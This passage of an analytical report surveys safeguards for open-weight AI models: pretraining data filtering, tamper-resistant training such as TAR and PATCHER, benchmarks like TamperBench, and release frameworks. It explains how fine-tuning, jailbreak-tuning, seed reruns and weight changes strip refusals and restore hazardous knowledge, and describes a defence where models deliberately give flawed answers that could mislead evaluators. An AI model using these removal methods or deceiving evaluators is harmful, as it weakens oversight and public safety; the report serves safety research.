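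The team also tried running both steps on all the data. This used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, including building the word list and training ModernBERT. Fixing a mistake can take much more computation because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover that its filter was poor only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

The team measured the effect with the WMDP-Bio questions, but a model can score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. To correct for this, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the scores in per cent.

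| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version of the test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that may be skill at spotting a plausible option. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

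### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the papers they had used to build the filter. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attacks for more than ten times as long as the best such safeguard the team tested.

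That is a big improvement from a low starting point. By my arithmetic, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models were trained on. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

They expect good data to be the harder thing to get, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This seems plausible for an amateur, but the figure probably overstates the obstacle. It includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker would not need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database.

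The team also tried to strengthen the filter's effect by training the model on false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the dangerous papers with errors in them, and the team mixed the results into the second phase of training. This didn't help, and on several tests the models answered the dangerous questions better than with filtering alone, perhaps because even incorrect biology made them more familiar with the subject.

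### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on the test documents but too expensive to run over a whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate.

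The filter lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% to 50% of the advantage on their multiple-choice test, and nearly all of it when the model couldn't compare the options. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough. An open-weight developer most needs to know whether the filter's effect survives fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues left for future work.

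Chen and colleagues also tried using Sonnet as a second check on the documents that the smaller model had flagged, but the resulting filter slightly *raised* the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the artificial documents on which they had compared the detectors. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by how well it sorts test documents, and has to train a model on the filtered data instead.

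OpenAI screened the training data for gpt-oss with a filter for weapons-related content that it had built for GPT-4o, and it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed-weight model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two did about equally well.

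Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, which I think goes a little too far. The comparison mostly tests the effect of halving the biology data. OpenAI did not train a second gpt-oss with the filtered documents put back, so the experiment can't show what the weapons filter achieved. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring because it may mean that an attacker would gain little from briefly training the model on more biology. It could also mean that gpt-oss had already learned most of what the tests cover.

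### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how much dangerous text remained after filtering. Halving a collection of biology papers probably keeps most of the important facts, since papers repeat one another. The word list in "Deep Ignorance" caught 98% of the dangerous papers in a labelled test set.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately introduced errors into the labels used to decide what to remove. They found that even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then also loses more of its useful knowledge.

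Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but much less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. They suggest that this is because, unlike detailed help with a pathogen, an abusive message requires no rare facts. Even thorough filtering is therefore unlikely to do much against harassment or scams.

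Companies publish so little about their filtering that it is hard to say more than this. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation the filtering used. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for "Deep Ignorance", told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

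A bigger model learns more from each document, so the few documents a filter misses might be enough to teach it the subject. The experiments published in 2026 are encouraging on this point, but none of those described here used a language model as large as the one in "Deep Ignorance".

Rathi and Radford trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. Their best method blanked out individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents. For example, it could remove a passage about a skin disease from a news report on the war in Syria while keeping the political coverage.

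To match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the computation when the filter removed documents, and less than one seven-thousandth when it removed tokens. Both methods worked better on larger models.

The results for fine-tuning are less reassuring. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. "Deep Ignorance" also filtered whole documents and reported a more than tenfold advantage, but it compared filtering with different safeguards and used a different test of success. I would put more weight on the direction of these results, which all favor filtering, than on the size of the advantage.

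Refusals are a further reason to prefer token removal to document filtering, since developers still want a filtered model to decline dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford found that the model trained with tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, despite knowing less about medicine. The model trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

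Two studies from autumn 2026 extend this work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Developers usually release biological models like these with open weights, so filtering may be one of the few safeguards available.

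*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. During pretraining on filtered text, it added training steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. This is a large gain for a simple change, and the method is well worth testing on a model large enough to be useful.

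All of these results come from models much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages the filter missed, or from a few examples in its prompt.

### Knowledge the model can look up

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on a paper's abstract, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because the rest of their training data had taught them to read scientific English well enough to use it.

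A search tool can automatically give a model the kind of material that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model adds little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing when the task is to find thirty papers, work out which ones matter and turn them into a plan, which people increasingly use AI agents to do. In OpenAI's tests, access to a browser improved gpt-oss's performance on practical biology more than extra training did.

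Circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness, because it made the models worse at using a dangerous passage even when the passage contained the answer. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage.

One consolation, according to Rathi and Radford, is that a model which has to look up and reason through an unfamiliar subject will write a lot about it along the way, giving a monitoring system more to detect. This helps a company that runs the model as a service, but not when someone runs a copy on their own computer.

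### What a filter removes by mistake, and what it misses

The "Deep Ignorance" word list catches nearly every document on the dangerous topics because it flags far too much. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. Even the version with ModernBERT removed a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a solvable engineering problem, and the general test scores suggest the excess filtering did little harm. Those tests might not reveal a loss that mattered to, say, a public health agency.

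Language is probably a more serious gap. The experiment's web text was in English, and so were the documents used to train ModernBERT. Some of the documents it wrongly removed were French translation exercises. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a filter that detects a dangerous method only in English would be of limited use to them. "Deep Ignorance" also covered only text, while newer open models such as Inkling are trained on images and sound as well.

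### Modules that a developer can leave out

If a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a vaccine laboratory gets the same weakened model as everyone else unless the developer pays for a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for producing versions with and without that knowledge from one run.

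GRAM adds several small blocks of weights to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology block always changes, while the shared weights change only some of the time. General text mainly changes the shared weights. Knowledge specific to virology therefore tends to collect in the virology block. The developer deletes that block to make a version without the knowledge.

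Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting blocks worked about as well as filtering the data, and one training run produced versions that would otherwise have needed five runs. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained each model only once at the two largest sizes.

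GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. When half of the training data is unlabelled, a filter lets unlabelled virology papers through. A GRAM model also trains on these papers, but much of what it learns from them still seems to end up in the virology block. After deletion, the model predicted text in the withheld subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. Sixty per cent is still a lot, but Roland and colleagues think that in small models much of it reflects general skill with language, which would explain why the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size.

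For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive blocks before publishing the files and could keep the complete model on its own servers. It would have to delete the blocks rather than switch them off, because anyone who received the files could switch them back on. The method has not yet faced a serious attack. Roland and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in the longest attack in "Deep Ignorance". They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which supported the work, says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale.

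### Why hacking is harder to remove

Filtering looks least promising in cyber security, where harmful abilities are closely tied to useful ones. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can limit such abilities as an open question. Defending a network requires understanding how attackers get in, and much of the skill involved is ordinary programming. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, it had to read a code change and work out what had been wrong before, as a good software engineer does when reviewing a colleague's work.

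Biology has a large body of specialised facts that most users never need, but hacking may not have an equivalent. The weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's cyber tests were mostly general ones, which developers are working hard to fix for commercial reasons. GRAM separated out cyber security as a subject, but it used academic papers as training material and tested how well the model predicted more of them. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding bugs.

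## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

After pretraining, when it is too late to filter the data, a developer can still try to train in safeguards that outsiders will struggle to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of these tamper-resistant safeguards in the past few years. Many did well in their inventors' tests, but few have held up when other people tried to break them.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

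Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to train the model to answer instead of refuse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful requests, each paired with an answer, was enough to do this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this more precisely in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Fine-tuning relies on gradients, which show how to change the weights slightly to make the desired answer more likely. Most safeguards make a harmful answer less likely without limiting these gradients. Li and colleagues show mathematically that two models can give identical answers and still learn a forbidden subject at different speeds. Testing how reliably a model refuses therefore reveals little about how long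 its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

Refusals can also weaken by accident, for instance when a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem from deliberate attack. A defence that a determined attacker can break may still protect against accidental weakening. Most of the research aims at the harder goal of stopping the attacker.

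### Unlearning and scrambled representations

Unlearning trains a finished model to do worse on a chosen set of hazardous text while doing as well as before on everything else. Che and colleagues found that unlearning can look complete until someone fine-tunes the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

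Another family of defences disrupts the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. RepNoise trains the model so that harmful text produces near-random noise at every layer. Later layers then receive little usable information, so an attacker should have to rebuild much of the model's processing. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, uses a similar idea.

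*Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a model protected with its method, RepNoise, still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper also acknowledges that the result depended heavily on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The defence withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed, but the same attack broke it in one pass with another.

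### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers can also attack the model themselves during training and reward it for staying safe afterwards. The best-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In slightly simplified notation, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

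λ₁ · E[ L_safe(a(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ).

Here a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the weights the attacker ends up with, and E is the average over many simulated attacks. L_safe is high if the attacked model is good at the dangerous subject. L_keep is high if the released model, before any attack, has lost ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts.

The objective has two levels because the attacker and the developer each solve their own optimization problem. At the inner level, the simulated attacker starts from θ and makes the model as dangerous as possible. At the outer level, the developer chooses θ so that even the attacker's best result is poor.

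In each round of training, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, measured how well the copy handled such text, and adjusted the original model to make the next attack less successful. Calculating exactly how a change in the original would affect the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation. They therefore treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, calculated which change would help at the shifted position, and applied it to the original. For the weapons-related subjects, they ran 750 rounds.

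The choice of L_safe mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain, so that it spread its guesses widely over the possible next words. With this version, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack. Models rewarded for high attacker training error, an obvious alternative, learned to make the error shoot up in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

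They then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each protected model, usually of 500 steps. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. "Best rival" is the lowest score after attack among the four other defences they tested.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best rival after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
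|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyber security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

No earlier defence had come close to this. But the protected models lost an average of nearly 11 percentage points on general knowledge, a large loss for a developer competing on benchmark scores. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time against the protected model, compared with 73% for the ordinary one.

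### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

Researchers usually measure durability in fine-tuning steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition that amounts to the following. Choose a set of attacks A and a level of dangerous ability that counts as success. The durability of the released weights θ is then

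T(θ) = the fewest steps in which any attack in A reaches that level.

Because T is a minimum, a single fast attack shows that durability is low. A developer who tests a few attacks and reports the quickest has only an upper limit on durability, because an untested attack could be faster even if every tested one was slow or failed. Tests of dangerous capability are also biased toward making a model look safer than it is.

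The amount of training in a step also varies, because researchers choose how many examples the model processes in each one. The default attack in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* runs for 2,000 steps of four examples each, or 8,000 examples counting repeats. One of the attacks on TAR runs for 1,000 steps but processes 64,000 examples. Comparing only the number of steps would make the first attack look twice as severe.

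The amount of data an attack needs matters if dangerous text is hard to find, and the amount of computation matters if the attacker is short of money. A useful measurement also records what happens to the model's ordinary abilities, because ruining them makes a defence useless to the developer and an attack of little use to the attacker.

Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A similar claim about a model would specify the kinds of modification, the data and the computing budget that the testers tried.

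### How repeat tests undid the early results

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on models that the original researchers had published. They mostly used attacks that the defences were meant to withstand, but small changes in the test produced very different results.

The simplest change was to repeat an attack with different random seeds. The original RepNoise tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two settings, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Each of the three exceeded 60% in at least one of the five runs. A real attacker can repeat a failed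 attempt and keep the best result, so the average of several runs understates the risk.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the defenders' own fine-tuning programs with a widely used public one. Modest changes to the training settings had a similar effect. Much of TAR's apparent strength came from instability in the first few steps of an attack, which a more stable training run avoided. The original paper had already reported that one common type of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, though it gave this little prominence.

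Some of the dangerous knowledge was available without any fine-tuning. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when testers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The developers later found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they released a second version. The chat format no longer exposed the knowledge in that version, but the model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

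The damage went well beyond biology. The original Llama model scored 74% on a set of school-level mathematics problems, while the second TAR model scored 5%. Its programming score fell from 55% to 21%. It also answered harmful requests outside the protected subject more often, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of its old refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which do not show whether a model can still write a coherent answer.

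These tests covered only two defences on fairly small models, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may improve, or may make some attacks harder to carry out. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

### TamperBench and the missing common test

Researchers have usually tested new defences with their own choice of attacks and metrics, which makes the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench*, first published in February 2026, applied one set of tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

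The benchmark used nine kinds of tampering: two that fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent accidents, six different forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one that altered the model's internal values while it was running. The researchers tried 40 groups of settings for each combination of model and attack, which addresses one of the main problems Qi and colleagues had found.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied with a dangerous request and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. This rule excludes attacks that leave the model willing but incompetent. Without the rule, the settings with the highest harm score for Qwen3-8B would have counted, even though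 they cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models failed against at least one attack, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from prompt attacks, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective. Altering the internal values of a running model was considerably less effective against the larger models.

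Of the five defended models, TAR did best in the worst case, scoring 0.12 lower than the undefended model. But its general-knowledge score was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's abilities and reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made practically no difference against malicious fine-tuning.

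The researchers themselves also applied seven published defences to three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both models for which the comparison is available. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to roughly chance and still failed to prevent most of the harm.

The defences looked better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack. Booster was much less effective on one of the Llama models, and no defence in this experiment was very effective against the full-strength attack. Results like these might justify using a defence to protect customers whose data contains a few harmful examples, if it doesn't damage the model too much.

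TamperBench tested whether models keep refusing, so its results do not apply directly to filtered models that lack the relevant knowledge. Its evidence on large models is also limited, but consistent with its other results. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Newer defences

TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, but a real attacker can easily continue for longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) proposes PATCHER, a method that simulates attacks of 300 steps. To save computation, PATCHER records the total shift an attack causes in the weights and reuses that shift for up to 1,000 steps of defensive training. Training still took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

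PATCHER was tested mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 2,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the protected model complied with 18% of the dangerous requests on one test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. TAR did worse than ordinary training in the same comparison, at 91%. PATCHER's advantage nearly disappeared when the attack used a different set of harmful examples, with the protected model complying with 71% of requests and the ordinary one with 76%. The advantage also shrank as the attacker used more data. This is a serious limitation because real attackers choose their own data.

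In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed preemptive unlearning, which aims to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject even if the model has never known it. This would make it a good complement to data filtering. The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material. It records which of the model's internal gates, the units that control how strongly signals pass through a layer, become more active as the copy learns. It then trains those gates in the original model to stay in a range where they barely respond to further training on that material.

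In one test, Li and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning facts about 20 invented authors. Their defence ranked first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, but its lead was often small and the protection was sometimes negligible. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the highest score an attacker could reach without badly damaging the model was 28% with this defence, 31% with the next-best defence and 50% with none. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in the study, an attacker using facts that the defender had not seen reached 98% with or without the defence.

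The results on dangerous biology look better. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model scored 34%, compared with 65% for the undefended one. But a model protected by RMU, an older unlearning method, scored 35% in the same test. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that their attacks restored an RMU-protected model to 65% on average. The two studies used different models, but a difference this large suggests that Li and colleagues' attack was fairly mild. It lasted only 150 steps. In the test with invented authors, they also tuned the attack's learning rate on the undefended model and reused it against every defence, whereas a real attacker would adjust it to each defence. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

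*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a different defense, in which models behave normally until someone removes their refusals and then give dangerous instructions that contain serious mistakes. Across eight models, between 51% and 90% of the answers to new hazardous requests had a flaw that the graders judged fatal. An attacker could partly overcome this by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. With 64 attempts per question, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models.

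This defence would be most useful against people who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and the security tests focused on attackers without an independent source of correct information. It could also mislead an honest outside evaluator who removes the refusals to measure a model's worst-case capability. The evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, unless the developer discloses the deception or supplies a version without it.

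### Whether "several hundred steps" still holds

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best tamper-resistant safeguards withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside researchers test them. Developers of new defences often report that theirs withstand thousands or tens of thousands.

The 2026 results give no strong reason to raise the estimate for safeguards added after pretraining. TamperBench did not count the steps each defence survived, but it was an outside test and no defence passed it. PATCHER's 2,000-step result comes from its own developers' test, which used relatively few examples, and compliance was still high when the attack data changed. Li and colleagues' attack was too short to show whether the estimate should rise.

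O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models themselves with a 10,000-step attack. This is a different case because filtering acts before and during pretraining. Later findings in 2026 were discouraging for both approaches. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that users may be able to bypass safeguards without changing the weights. Rosati and colleagues found, in runs of about 300 steps, that changing the form of the weights removed much of the filtered models' apparent resistance. The change took little compute and left the model's answers the same.

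An estimate measured in fine-tuning steps may also become less useful as models grow, because nobody has tested these defences on a model the size of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, describes research on mathematically verifiable security limits as promising but also untested at frontier scale.

### Paying once for many users

Even an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models at about $200. These figures cover computing but not the work of finding suitable data.

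A stronger defence would make a model's safeguards more expensive to remove, but only one person has to pay for the removal. Suppose removal costs $200 and a new defence raises this to $20,000. If 1,000 people wanted an unrestricted model and each had to make one, the total cost would rise from $200,000 to $20 million, and most of them would presumably give up. But if one person pays the $20,000 and publishes the result, the average cost is $20 per user, a tenth of what each would have paid before the defence existed. Those who download the published model pay almost nothing.

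Someone usually publishes an unrestricted version of a popular model, since many people want one for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of such derivatives. A defence that protects all of a model's refusals therefore has to be so hard to remove that it deters even the most motivated person in a very large group.

The argument is weaker for specialised knowledge. Far fewer people want a model with its virology knowledge restored, and a person who restores it for an attack has good reason to keep the model secret. Others may then have to do all the work themselves. A legitimate laboratory could still restore the knowledge and publish its model, but that is less likely than a hobbyist publishing a model with its refusals removed. Tamper resistance may therefore be more useful for keeping a narrow body of dangerous knowledge out of a model than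 for protecting refusals in general.

Making safeguards harder and more expensive to remove can also help before anyone publishes a modified version. Some people will lack the money or patience to make their own, and others will not trust a file from a stranger. If the first good modified version takes three months to appear instead of three days, defenders have almost three more months to prepare. Lack of technical skill is a less dependable obstacle than it used to be, because AI agents can now do much of the engineering that fine-tuning requires.

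*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates how strong a defence must be to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000. If computing costs fall only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the attack would need to cost about $27,000 today. If more efficient training methods bring the decline to a factor of 4.2 a year, it would need to cost about $700,000. The second rate is quite uncertain. No defence can make the attack cost more than training a similar model from scratch, which is also getting cheaper.

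These calculations assume that each attacker pays separately, so sharing would raise the required cost further. Larger models might help, because each step of fine-tuning costs more. The essay's figures start from $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters. They imply that a model 100 times larger would meet the $27,000 target if its safeguards lasted about 1.4 times as many steps, and the $700,000 target if they lasted roughly 35 times as many. The essay's author found no published measurements of how resistance changes with size, and suspects that larger models may need fewer steps because they learn more from each example.

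## Release decisions that cannot be reversed

Safeguards built into the weights often fail once other people fine-tune the model, so a developer's main protection against a dangerous model is not to publish its weights. AI companies designed their release procedures around hosted models, which they can restrict or withdraw if they later find a problem.

### How developers approve a hosted model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Google tests whether a new model reaches any of a list of capability thresholds, ignoring the effect of its safeguards. If the model reaches one, Google adds safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring, and checks how well they work. It then assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and decides whether to accept it.

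Before deciding whether to deploy a model, OpenAI prepares one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to the company's latest update to the procedure, its Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders whether to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for the release. Astra's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

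Every step changes if a company plans to publish the weights. It has to test the versions that other people could make. It can count only the safeguards built into the weights, and only to the extent that they resist removal. It has to assess the residual risk over the model's whole useful life, because it cannot tighten a filter or close an account after a later review. If OpenAI had released Astra's weights, it could not have relied on monitoring to make the model safe.

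Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot go back to only hosting the model. A developer that is unsure of its test results and expects better evidence soon therefore gains something by waiting, since it can still publish later. If it expects no new evidence, waiting only delays both the benefits and the risks.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the most detailed attempt to rewrite the procedure for open weights. Z.ai, the open-weight developer that makes the GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They adapted a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, looking for measures that fail when the developer cannot control access, monitor use or undo a release. The new framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities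 approach or match the frontier.

The framework bases its capability thresholds on four dimensions and calls for setting them lower than closed-weight developers do. Lower thresholds would make it harder for Z.ai to publish model weights, even though the company has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when anyone can download the weights |
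|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, under which rules and with what oversight | People can run it anywhere, from a hospital to a private project, and nobody can keep track of them all. |
| Threat source | The attackers, accidents and faults in the model that could lead to harm | Attackers at every level of skill get access at the same time. |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular kind of harm possible | The developer has to consider what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. |
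| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover from it | Defenders can also adapt the model and run it on their own systems. |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if DNA synthesis companies had started checking every order by then. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to make one overall judgment but give no formula or numbers for it, so two careful developers could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

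A hosted service's refusals, filters and account bans reduce the risk, so a company can tolerate a more capable model behind them. Publishing the weights removes most of that protection, which is the argument for lower thresholds. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four kinds of people who then get the model: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups also help one another, since ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards.

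How far a developer should lower a threshold depends on how it tested the model. It needs a large margin if it tested only the unmodified model, since that test leaves out what an attacker might do to it. If the developer removed the refusals and fine-tuned the model for harm before testing, the results already include part of that risk, and the full margin would count that part twice. The developer still needs some margin for what its tests missed and because it cannot withdraw the model.

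The framework then sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The residual risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation, and should follow the effects through whatever feedback it can get.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
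- **Red:** The model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats. The developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

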